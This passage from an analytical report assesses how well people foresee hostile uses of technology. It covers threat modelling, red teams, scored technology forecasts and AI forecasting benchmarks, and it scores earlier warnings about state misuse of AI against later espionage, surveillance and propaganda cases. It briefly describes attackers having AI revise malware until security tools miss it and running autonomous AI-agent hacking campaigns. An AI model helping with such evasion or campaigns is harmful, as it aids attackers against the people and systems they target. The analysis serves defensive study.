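| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers reserved for others | An ordinary user obtains an administrator's controls |

The team first draws a diagram of the system's users, programs and data stores, and the flows between them. It marks where data cross from something the company controls to something it does not. For each part of the diagram, the team then asks which of the six threats apply and decides what to do about them. A clear advantage over an open search for affordances is that the team knows when it has finished.

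A STRIDE review may miss the most important abuse. A security service can enter a list of phone numbers into an app's search feature to see which dissidents use it. The feature is working as designed, and the service doesn't need to break in or impersonate anyone. A team might list this under information disclosure, but only if someone realises that merely having the app can put a person in danger. STRIDE mainly concerns attacks on a system, whereas the Internet Research Agency and the consultant in Mali used systems to harm other people. Some later methods fill part of this gap. LINDDUN, which researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven developed for privacy, includes a category for detecting that somebody uses a service. AI companies' threat models also have to cover customers who misuse a product without attacking it.

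STRIDE misses many even of the threats it is designed to find. In *A Descriptive Study of Microsoft's Threat Modeling Technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015), 57 master's students in computer science applied it in teams. About four-fifths of the threats they listed were valid, but they found only a little over a third of those they should have found. They were also slow, producing fewer than two valid threats an hour.

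If a system had 50 real threats, a typical team with those results would list about 18 of them, along with four incorrect ones. A manager who checked the list would find most of it sound and might conclude that the team had been thorough. Experienced engineers would probably do better than students, but researchers can only count a threat as missed if somebody has thought of it, so true recall may have been even lower. The study also had no group using another method, so it doesn't show whether STRIDE is better than brainstorming.

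### Estimating what both teams missed

A company has no complete list of the threats to its own product, but it can estimate what share of them its threat modelling finds by having two teams work separately and checking how much their lists overlap. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting how many fish in the next catch have marks.

Suppose that one team lists 24 threats and another lists 20, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 24, or half. If it found half of all the threats as well, its 20 must be half of the total, which is therefore 40:

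Estimated total = (24 × 20) / 12 = 40

Together the teams found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different threats. By this estimate they missed eight, so their joint recall was 80%. Because the numbers are small, the true total could easily be anywhere from 32 to about 48, even if all the assumptions hold.

The main assumption is that the second team is no more likely to find a threat the first team found than one it missed. That is rarely true, because some threats are obvious to everyone and others require knowledge that neither team has. Suppose there are 30 obvious threats, each of which a team has a 70% chance of finding, and 30 obscure ones, each with a 10% chance. Each team will find about 24 threats, and about 15 will be on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 38, although there are 60.

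In the extreme case, neither team can recognise a whole class of threats. If both teams in the first pair had missed another 20 threats because nobody on either team knew how a security service works, their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 40. Their joint recall, however, would be 32 out of 60, or 53%, instead of 80%. The estimate should therefore usually be treated as a minimum. Two teams of engineers from the same office who agree on nearly everything may be overlooking the same threats.

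The estimate can also be too high. If one team studies the login system and the other studies payments, they will have few threats in common however thorough they are. Invented threats also inflate the estimate, since two teams are unlikely to invent the same ones. The result also depends on whether the judge counts "foreign agents open accounts" and "spies pose as customers" as one threat or two. If the judge in the first example had accepted 10 matches instead of 12, the estimate would have been 48.

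A company could get more from the exercise by choosing teams with different knowledge, such as its own engineers and a group of exiled journalists. If their lists hardly overlapped, the formula would give a huge and unreliable total, but the company would learn that its engineers were missing things the journalists could see.

### Devil's advocates and red teams

A group can also appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against a plan whatever he or she really thinks of it. In experiments, groups that heard a devil's advocate have generally made better decisions than groups that only heard an expert's recommendation. But the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that a person who sincerely disagreed led others to think of more and better ideas than a devil's advocate did. People sometimes responded to the devil's advocate by thinking of more arguments for their original view.

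This seems at odds with Green's finding that acting works. A possible explanation is that a group can dismiss a devil's advocate as someone doing a job and go ahead as planned. In a simulated interaction, however, management can't get an agreement without the union's consent, even though a student is playing the union leader.

A red team plays the attacker, often by trying to break into the real system. A success is strong evidence that an attack is possible, because an engineer can hardly dismiss a break-in as far-fetched. A failure is much weaker evidence that the system is safe, because a red team typically has a few weeks, a budget and rules about what it may touch, while a foreign intelligence service may have years and can bribe an employee. Controlled experiments on red teams are scarce, and most reports of their value come from people who run or hire them. These reports seldom record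 whether real attackers later did what the red team had done. Companies that investigate actual misuse could test how well a red team predicts attacks by having it write down the attacks it expects, with dates and probabilities, and comparing them with what the investigators find.

Managers may reject the result even when they have played the opponent themselves. In 1999 New Zealand's government divided its electricity generator into three competing companies. Executives at a rival, Contact Energy, role-played the managers of the generating companies to find out how those managers would behave in the new market. The executives ignored the result because it was so unlike what they believed their competitors would do. One of Contact's managers later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

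## How accurate have scored technology forecasts been?

Long-range technology forecasts can only be scored decades later, and few people go back to do it. Researchers who have done so report success rates from 14% to 89%, and much of that spread comes from differences in their scoring rules.

### Military technology in 2020

In the 1990s, many American writers tried to describe the weapons of 2020. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) checked 81 of their predictions, taken from a magazine article, a think-tank report, an analyst's book, an Army project and a novel. One prediction was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions, and could skip subjects they didn't know well.

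A prediction counted as true if somebody in a technologically developed country had built the system and tested it successfully, offered it for sale or put it to use, even experimentally. The judges could give part marks, and the average was 0.76. The score is 81% if predictions with at least half marks count as correct, and 89% if a prediction only has to point to a line of research that has advanced and still attracts investment. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) restated the result for the NATO Defense College as "76% or better".

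Predictions about information technology did much better than the rest. The 38 statements about sensors, cyber and electronic warfare, and command systems averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Category averages ranged from 0.50 for weapons fired at visible targets to 0.95 for sensors. The gap between information and physical technologies is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0044, or 0.035 under a stricter definition of a correct forecast).

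The overall score probably overstates how well the forecasters did. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to judge, such as "growing role of information". That is reasonable for a study of accuracy, but a manager using the original books would have had to read the vague statements too. If there had been 20 of them and each had counted as a failure, the score would have fallen from 76% to 61%.

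Some predictions were also easy. One, made in 1996, was that a cruise missile would be stealthy, when the US Air Force already had a stealthy cruise missile, the AGM-129. The original prediction may have been more ambitious, because Kott and Perconti shortened the statements and removed caveats. When a forecaster wrote that a weapon was possible if research went well, the judges scored the claim that it would exist by 2020. This may have hurt careful forecasters and helped lucky ones, and it makes calibration impossible to measure.

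The sources also contradicted one another. In the novel, an aircraft carried a working electromagnetic gun, while the analyst predicted that no such gun would be available on ground or air platforms. An average score across both would not have helped a reader in 2000 decide which to believe. The 89% figure is even weaker evidence, since it partly measures whether the military kept investing in ideas that people close to it had favoured.

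Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count important technologies that nobody on their list had predicted, which may be the largest gap. Their 76% is therefore a kind of hit rate, and the share of important technologies that the forecasters predicted is unknown.

Officials who want money for a weapon may be much less reliable. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) describes how the US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic rail gun before cancelling it in 2021. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army said that engineers had solved all the major problems of a missile defence system. The only site the United States opened, in 1975, closed within months because of its cost and doubts that it would work against a large attack. Lin chose these cases to illustrate excessive optimism, so they don't show how often such projects fail. Kott and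 Perconti's sample doesn't show how accurate the Pentagon's own planners were, but Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, argues that the Army should have foreseen in the 1990s that the technology for its Future Combat System was decades away.

### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel of eight judged fewer than half of them good and timely, meaning that their average rating was at least "Okay", the second-highest rating on a five-point scale. Muehlhauser (2017), who studied long-range forecasting for the American funder Open Philanthropy, puts the share at about 45%.

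Predictions about computers and communication were again the most accurate, with about 80% right, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. Kahn and Wiener correctly expected businesses to use computers everywhere, but also expected people to hibernate for months and engineers to dig with nuclear explosives. Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967. The same pattern in two audits is encouraging for software builders, but they can't tell from a steady trend in computing power what people will do with it.

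Kahn and Wiener seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. That could mean they thought most of the innovations only fairly likely, but Muehlhauser found evidence of greater confidence in a second list of 25 "less likely" developments. They gave those odds between one to five and five to one, or probabilities of 17% to 83%, so the first 100 must have seemed more than 83% likely. If they had given each of the 100 a 90% chance and 45 had come true, their Brier score would have been 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

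The panellists differed widely over how many predictions had come true. They agreed about direct satellite broadcasts to homes but disagreed about vaguer predictions, such as new techniques for keeping fit, which almost anything might satisfy. A field's reputation can also depend on who scores its predictions. According to a summary of Dan Luu's *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Luu examined futurists' old predictions in detail and judged their record quite bad, while earlier reviewers had been kinder.

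### Getting the date right

A forecast is much harder to get right if the event has to happen close to the predicted time. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) counted a forecast as successful if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a technology predicted in 1990 to appear in 2010 had to appear between 2004 and 2016. By this rule, 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

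Under Kott and Perconti's rule, a technology predicted for 2020 could have arrived in 2001 and still counted as a success. So the two results don't contradict each other, and they don't show that military forecasters are five times as good as everyone else.

| Audit | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations by 2000 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
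| Fye and colleagues | Technologies more than ten years ahead | Arrival within 30% of the forecast period | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies by 2020 | Average of full and part marks | 76% |
| Kott and Perconti | The same 81 | At least half marks | 81% |
| Kott and Perconti | The same 81 | Research still promising | 89% |

Of the nine attributes that Fye and colleagues examined, only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts from quantitative methods were the most accurate, but experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually. Experts may therefore be more useful for predicting whether something will happen, and trend lines for predicting when. A company could ask experts which abilities a model might gain and use measured trends to estimate the dates.

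Open Philanthropy paid for a follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), on forecasts of ten years or more about technology and other subjects, such as population, energy and the economy. Mullins again found that trend analysis beat expert opinion. She found no difference in accuracy between forecasts of ten years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years. This is compatible with the earlier result, since accuracy may fall during the first decade and then level off.

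Mullins and her team could verify only 57% of the 761 forecasts they meant to check, because they ran out of time or couldn't find reliable records. Forecasts about things that governments measure regularly may be easier both to verify and to make. If so, the verified sample overstates how accurate the forecasts were. Whether a forecast counts as fulfilled also depends heavily on its wording. In her report, a prediction that flying cars would exist by 2010 counts as fulfilled because someone had built one, but a prediction that they would be commonplace does not.

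Muehlhauser (2019) commissioned this study but still concluded, in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, that we can learn little from old forecasts about how well people can predict ten years ahead. The forecasters seldom stated how confident they were. There is also usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, such as extending the existing trend, so a high score may mean only that the questions were easy.

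### What tournaments added

Forecasting tournaments leave little room for generous scoring, because the organisers score many people on the same questions by the same rule. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the best-known entrant, the Good Judgment Project, in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011.

The project randomly assigned volunteers to different methods of improving forecasts. A short course in reasoning about probability and working in a team each improved accuracy. The organisers then put the best performers, whom they called superforecasters, into teams of their own, and they mostly stayed ahead in later years. Combining many forecasts helped further, especially when the organisers gave more weight to people with good records and moved the average closer to 0 or 100%. Moving the average makes sense because each person knows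 only part of the evidence and so tends to be too cautious.

But most of the questions, as Muehlhauser points out, were about events one to six months away. The results are good evidence that a company can train people to judge whether an event will happen within a few months, though they provide little evidence about whether the same people could foresee how a government will use a product five years after its release.

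The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried longer questions. In 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to discuss threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of its 172 questions to come due. Both groups badly underestimated AI. They gave the following probabilities to the results that AI systems achieved:

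| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

These four surprises are not independent, because faster general progress in AI would produce all of them. But the forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more machines removing carbon dioxide from the air. Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

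Individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so a forecast of no change was hard to beat. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not clearly beat extending the trend. A team forecasting the abilities of AI models should probably start from the trend line and depart from it only with good reason.

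The organisers had also hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose views about catastrophe deserved more trust, but they found almost no correlation between accuracy and those views. People who predict next year's AI test scores well may have no special insight into whether AI will endanger humanity, and perhaps none into how a security service will use it.

### AI systems as forecasters

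AI systems have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters on short-range questions. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly pits ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that the professionals won the summer round by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). They had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

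Despite the tie, there may still be a modest difference in accuracy. In the spring of 2026 the bots trailed by 1.25 points, and *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a margin of error from a 4.87-point deficit to a 2.37-point lead. People also took the first four places in the summer's individual ranking. A combined forecast from all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, which is a reason not to average in large numbers of weak forecasters.

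A second comparison, ForecastBench, produced a similar result. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how those forecasters would have done on newer questions.

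Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it objects that many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where quick access to data matters more than judgement, and that with so many systems entering, one will eventually match the human score by luck. In *Not So Fast*, it adds that an AI system that follows market prices will overreact whenever the markets do. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the dispute, but its point about markets is relevant to hostile state use. Markets seldom price the chance that an army will smuggle satellite terminals, so an AI forecaster would have to estimate it without a market price.

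Metaculus distrusts several early claims of superhuman AI forecasting because they rest on forecasts of past events, whose outcomes may have leaked to the models. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses up to May, also reports that the better bots search repeatedly, combine several forecasts and often work out how frequently similar events have happened. The top 15 bots in one tournament spent about $1.40 per question. At that price a company could afford to ask hundreds of questions a month, though writing good ones would still take people's time.

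### What will be possible, and who will use it

Most of this record concerns what technology will be able to do, and little of it concerns who will use the technology or against whom. Kott and Perconti separated these questions on purpose. They left out strategic questions, ignored which country had a technology, and did not require that anyone had used it in war, because that depends on politics. They wrote that technology and "politico-military dynamics" should be forecast separately. SpaceX could have had a perfect forecast of armed drones and still not known that Russian crews would steer them through Starlink.

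Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, similarly separate what AI systems can do, where people deploy them and how society changes. In a survey they cite, the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116. Both dates may well be wrong, but the 69-year gap shows how far apart experts can place a capability and its use.

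The division matters because a hostile use needs both a capability and someone who decides to use it. Suppose a company estimates a 90% chance that its models will be able to find dissidents in leaked phone data within two years, a 50% chance that a particular security service would then try this, and a 20% chance that a service that tried would choose this company's model. The probability of the abuse is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 9%. If the true figure for the capability is 76%, that probability falls only to 7.6%. But if the service is 60% likely to choose this model, perhaps because it is the cheapest, the probability triples to 27%. The audits and AI benchmarks help mainly with the capability estimate, which matters least in this example.

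In the older cases, there was little doubt about what the technology could do. Anyone could open a false Facebook account in 2015, and Ukraine had already shown that Starlink could guide drones. The capabilities of AI models, however, are changing quickly, and the 2022 forecasters underestimated the pace. A developer who relied on their forecasts might have expected to have years longer to prepare for an operation like GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude.

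Some scored forecasts concern governments. Before the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock asked experts questions about world politics up to 25 years ahead, including whether particular states would deploy nuclear or biological weapons. Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, found that accuracy fell faster with time on subjects where experts had no advantage in the shorter forecasts. They also tested how much the results depended on single events. The experts' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from ACLED, a database of political violence and protest. Such questions are closer to hostile state use than a mathematics test is, but forecasting how many clashes a country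 will have next month doesn't involve predicting that a state will find a new use for somebody's product.

State cyber operations and AI misuse are difficult subjects for forecasting tournaments because someone has to establish what happened, and investigators may take years to identify the culprit or never do so. A tournament could ask whether a developer will report, by the end of 2027, that a state used its model to track exiles. But the answer would depend on the developer's ability to detect the tracking and willingness to publish, as well as on what the state does. A forecaster who is 90% sure that the tracking will happen, and thinks there is a one in three chance that the developer would detect and report it if it did, should answer 30%. A reader who took that 30% as the chance of the tracking itself would greatly underestimate the risk.

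## How well have AI researchers' warnings about state misuse held up?

AI researchers warned that states would misuse their work years before Anthropic caught any doing so. They published these warnings in reports rather than as tournament forecasts, so the warnings have no Brier scores, but some of the claims are concrete enough to compare with what happened. Three of the best-known warnings date from 2018, 2019 and 2023.

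### Three warnings

The 2018 warning grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Its 36 listed participants came mostly from universities, research institutes and technology companies. They heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then split into groups to discuss possible attacks and defences. The next day a smaller group voted on which defences seemed useful and practical. Participants could repeat what they heard but not say who said it, so nobody can now check whose forecasts were most accurate.

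A year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report with 26 authors, presented the results along with further research. It covered only technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years, and stated that its scenarios were not "definitive forecasts".

OpenAI gave the 2019 warning in February, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that the company then monitored forums known for disinformation and hate, consulted security experts and officials, and let four outside research groups study the model.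 OpenAI released two larger versions in May and August, and the largest in November.

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) addressed a narrower question: how language models would change covert or deceptive efforts to sway public opinion. OpenAI and research centres at Stanford and Georgetown circulated a draft, discussed it with 30 experts on disinformation and machine learning at a two-day workshop in October 2021, and spent months on further research.

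These warnings were not independent. Miles Brundage co-wrote the first two reports and attended the workshop for the third. Shahar Avin also attended that workshop and had helped run the one in Oxford. Agreement among the three reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

### What the researchers predicted

None of the three reports gave a probability for anything a state would do. The closest was an outside survey cited in the 2018 report, in which 62% of respondents at Black Hat, a security conference, expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. That figure is a share of respondents rather than a probability, and it covers all attackers, not just states. The respondents' prediction is also hard to check. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but they noted that investigators often can't tell AI from human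 labour or simpler automation.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* groups its scenarios under 19 headings, from automated hacking to swarms of drones. Only one heading names a state as the culprit, for using automated surveillance to suppress dissent. In the accompanying story, a man called Avinash posts angry rants about corruption and orders some smoke bombs for a protest. The next day a police officer comes to his workplace because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him.

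The argument behind the story was that AI would help authoritarian governments decide whom to watch and make watching each person cheaper. These governments could already gather data on most of their citizens, but many could not afford to use it efficiently.

Brundage and colleagues also expected criminals and states to use AI for hacking, and described one method in detail. Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, a service that checks it with more than 60 security tools. An attacker could submit many variants of a malicious program and use AI to learn which ones the tools missed.

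Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential misusers of GPT-2 into three tiers: people with few skills, people who could build something like a spam tool, and well-resourced groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored hackers. They thought the top tier was the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse the model. They also expected someone to eventually offer an easy-to-use public service for producing synthetic text in bulk, though they couldn't say when.

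Goldstein and colleagues listed seven ways in which language models might change propaganda and were most exact about its cost. Suppose a propagandist pays staff an hourly wage *w*, and each person writes *H* posts an hour. A post then costs *w/H*. If a model writes the posts, a person only has to review them, at a rate of *R* an hour. If a fraction *p* of the model's posts are usable, the person must review 1/*p* posts to find one, at a cost of *w/(pR)*. Leaving aside the cost of running the model, which can be tiny, the model is cheaper when:

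R / H > 1 / p

If one post in five is usable, the model saves money as long as a person can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. Most people can easily do that, so the researchers had good grounds for their "high confidence judgment" that language models would be useful for influence operations. But they described their projections as plausible futures, "not intended as explicit forecasts", and the formula covers only the cost of producing posts, not whether anyone reads them.

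### Scoring the claims

In the table, "borne out" means the use or development described in the warning clearly happened. "Early" means it happened well after the warning implied, or only in part. "Too vague" means the researchers named no amount, date or observation that would show whether the warning had come true.

| Warning | Claim | Record to late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AI will make it cheaper for authoritarian states to monitor individuals | One Chinese office used Claude to produce thousands of investigations a month | Borne out |
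| 2018 | States will use AI to automate hacking, with technology plausible by 2023 | The GTG-1002 campaign in September 2025 | Early |
| 2018 | Attackers will use AI to revise malware until security tools miss it | The Russian group GTG-20006 did this in 2026 | Borne out |
| 2018 | Highly realistic fake videos of state leaders will appear | By January 2023, a crude fake of President Zelensky telling his troops to surrender | Early |
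| 2018 | People will be much harder to protect from manipulation than computers from hacking | AI-assisted break-ins succeeded, while most AI propaganda campaigns that Anthropic caught drew little or no authentic engagement | Wrong so far, for propaganda |
| 2019 | State-backed groups are the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2 | OpenAI could not observe them | Too vague |
| 2019 | An easy public service will produce synthetic text in bulk | Commercial chatbots, which state offices use for routine reports | Borne out |
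| 2023 | Language models will be useful for influence operations | State propaganda institutions used Claude | Borne out |
| 2023 | There will be more propagandists, and hired firms will matter more | No count from before and after | Too vague |
| 2023 | Propaganda will become more persuasive | Good results in experiments, little engagement in real campaigns | Early |
| 2023 | Propaganda will become harder to discover | Undiscovered campaigns leave no public record | Too vague |
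| 2023 | Models may enable new tactics, such as one-to-one persuasion by chatbot | "May enable" is true even if nobody tries it | Too vague |

Four of the twelve claims (33%) were borne out. The hit rate rises to 50% if the four vague claims are excluded, and to 88% if the early ones are also counted as correct. As with the old forecasts of military technology, the scoring rule matters more than any single judgement. The twelve are also only the clearest claims about states, or about tools that states later used, and a reader in 2018 would have had to weigh all 19 headings.

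The prediction about malware is the most impressive because it describes how the attack would work, but it was a fairly short step from existing research. Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote the report, had already helped to train a system that altered malicious programs until antivirus software missed them. The surveillance prediction also started from existing practice, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that some of their scenarios were already occurring in limited form. Their assumption that attackers would eventually adopt what researchers had demonstrated held up better than their judgment of how long this would take.

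OpenAI's timing was less accurate. Nine months after announcing GPT-2, it had found "minimal evidence of misuse". People on public forums had discussed misusing the model, but they showed little technical understanding. OpenAI thought media coverage of its announcement had prompted the discussions, which had declined by mid-May.

This is decent evidence about amateurs but very weak evidence about states. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that state-backed groups were hard to observe and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting them. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but did not say which ones or what those governments had tried.

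GPT-2 was good enough to be misused. In October 2019, Idaho asked for public comments on a change to Medicaid, its health programme for people on low incomes, and a Harvard medical student submitted comments that GPT-2 had written. Volunteers later could not tell them from comments written by people.

### What the aggregate data show

These scores are based on individual investigations. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) takes a broader view, analysing 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches 13,873 recorded actions to ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' techniques.

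Two-thirds of the accounts (560) had used AI to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network after breaking in. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

Much of this fits the 2018 report, which expected AI to expand existing threats by letting more people carry out attacks that once required skill. Every recorded action fell into an existing ATT&CK category. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). That gap is small, but the counts don't measure whether the techniques succeeded.

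The catalogue had no category for an AI agent that links many steps together and decides what to do next, which is how GTG-1002 worked. GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk attackers used about as many. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a similar trend in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. The September edition (2026) is subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy", and the November edition describes attackers increasingly deploying frameworks in which several AI agents work autonomously.

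The rise from 33% to 56% is harder to interpret. The risk score adds together the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so an account can score highly without having harmed anyone. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Better detection could in principle explain all of it. Suppose that in each half of the year, 300 dangerous accounts and 600 less dangerous ones misuse a model. In the first half, the company catches 20% of each group, or 60 and 120 accounts, so a third of those it catches are dangerous. In the second half, it gets better at spotting dangerous accounts and catches 50% of them, but still catches 20% of the others. It now catches 150 and 120, so the dangerous share rises to 56% even though the misuse has not changed. Guru and colleagues have other evidence of a real change, since attackers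 increasingly asked for help with work inside networks they had already entered, but better detection might have revealed more of that too.

The analysis also gives no count of accounts that belonged to states. It supports the prediction that AI would help attackers in general, but it can't show whether governments made up a growing or shrinking share of those attackers.

### Why company reports are a biased sample

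An AI company sees little misuse of models other than its own. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) points out that skilled attackers may use open-source models or another provider to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so Anthropic's data probably understate what the best attackers do. The data may be least complete for foreign intelligence services, since they are among the most skilled attackers.

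The same problem affects trends. Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or get malware onto a computer, became 8.6% less common in Anthropic's data from the first half of the year to the second. Mishcon de Reya takes this as a sign that attackers had moved on to more significant uses of AI, but they may instead have moved to a different model. Google's reports help a little because they cover other companies' tools as well as its own Gemini models.

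Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic writes that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Someone who reads only such reports will overestimate how capable and inventive the average misuser is. The 832 accounts are a broader sample, but Anthropic included only those with enough detail to classify, which probably favours long-running operations and accounts its staff had investigated closely.

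Surveillance that uses AI is easier to miss than malware. An automated filter trained on earlier hacking will catch similar hacking, but an official who asks for a summary of twenty news articles looks like any other office worker. This uneven detection makes the warnings hard to assess, because a company that reads a warning about hacking will build tools to detect hacking and later publish cases that seem to confirm the warning.

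Publicity also affects which cases companies disclose. A company that catches spies looks responsible, and a story about spies who relied on its model also advertises the model. Cases that it noticed far too late are less attractive to publish, although Anthropic has disclosed some. An American company may also be slower to accuse its own government, which can be a customer, than to accuse Russia's.

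Companies' reports exaggerate how sophisticated misuse is, because they choose the most striking cases, and understate how much of it there is, because each company sees only the use of its own models. They are good evidence that states have done particular things with AI, but not of how often. The reports are therefore enough to confirm several of the warnings, but the lack of a reported case doesn't show that a prediction was wrong.

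### Influence operations: overblown, or right and early?

Sceptics have a good case that researchers exaggerated the danger of AI propaganda. OpenAI held back GPT-2 for nine months and found hardly any misuse. Seven years after GPT-2 was announced, models were far better, but most of the influence operations that Anthropic caught still attracted almost no genuine interest. The Internet Research Agency drew millions of engagements on Facebook without a language model.

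A sceptic would add that writing posts was never the hard part of propaganda. Suppose $1,000 buys a propagandist 1,000 posts written by people or 2,000 written with AI. If the audience has time to read only 500, using AI doesn't increase the number read. Goldstein and colleagues themselves wrote that influence operations did not need AI to succeed, and that better models might bring diminishing returns if most campaigns relied on large numbers of short posts.

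In the researchers' defense, their central forecast was about use and cost. States do now use language models for propaganda, and the models are cheaper than human writers. Low engagement may also be partly due to enforcement, because a campaign that a company shuts down early has little time to gain followers. The figures also leave out any campaigns that escaped notice, which may have done better.

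Experiments offer some support for the defenders. In one, propaganda articles by GPT-3, a model from 2020, were nearly as persuasive as articles from real covert campaigns. In another, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered both kinds equally often on some topics, and answered GPT-3's only slightly less often on others. These experiments show that AI can write well enough to persuade, but not that a propagandist can get people to read the result. Participants in the first experiment had agreed to read the articles, and legislators have a reason to answer their mail, but people scrolling through social media have no similar reason to read propaganda.

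On balance, the forecasters correctly predicted adoption early, but the evidence for a large effect on public opinion is still weak. A better test would compare AI-written and human-written campaigns of similar size after the same number of days online. If the AI campaigns were no more effective per dollar, cheaper text would have made little difference to propaganda.

### The office work they missed

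The 2018 report was right that AI would make surveillance cheaper, but it described a different kind of system from the one many officials ended up using. Brundage and colleagues imagined state platforms that automatically processed images and sound and predicted who would cause trouble. They discussed repurposed commercial AI mainly as a terrorist threat, such as drones or driverless cars loaded with explosives. The Chinese offices repurposed commercial AI for state surveillance, opening accounts with an assistant and having it write their briefings and files.

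A company that relied on the report might have expected dictators to build or buy their own surveillance systems, and terrorists to be the ones repurposing its products. It would have had little reason to worry about customers using its products for paperwork.

The later warnings were narrower. OpenAI's concerns about GPT-2, like those in the 2023 study by Goldstein and colleagues, were almost all about the text a model could write. A surveillance office also needs software that can analyze text, because it has more articles, posts and records than its staff can read. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately left out other forms of information control, which was a sensible way to keep a long study manageable. But they noted that a single model could already sort tweets by sentiment and write summaries, both of which would be useful to such an office.

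Meta's 2022 licence for its language model OPT-175B already prohibited use for "purposes of surveillance". The ban shows that the general idea was available to the researchers who left it out, though it doesn't show that anyone had pictured a clerk preparing a daily briefing on exiles.

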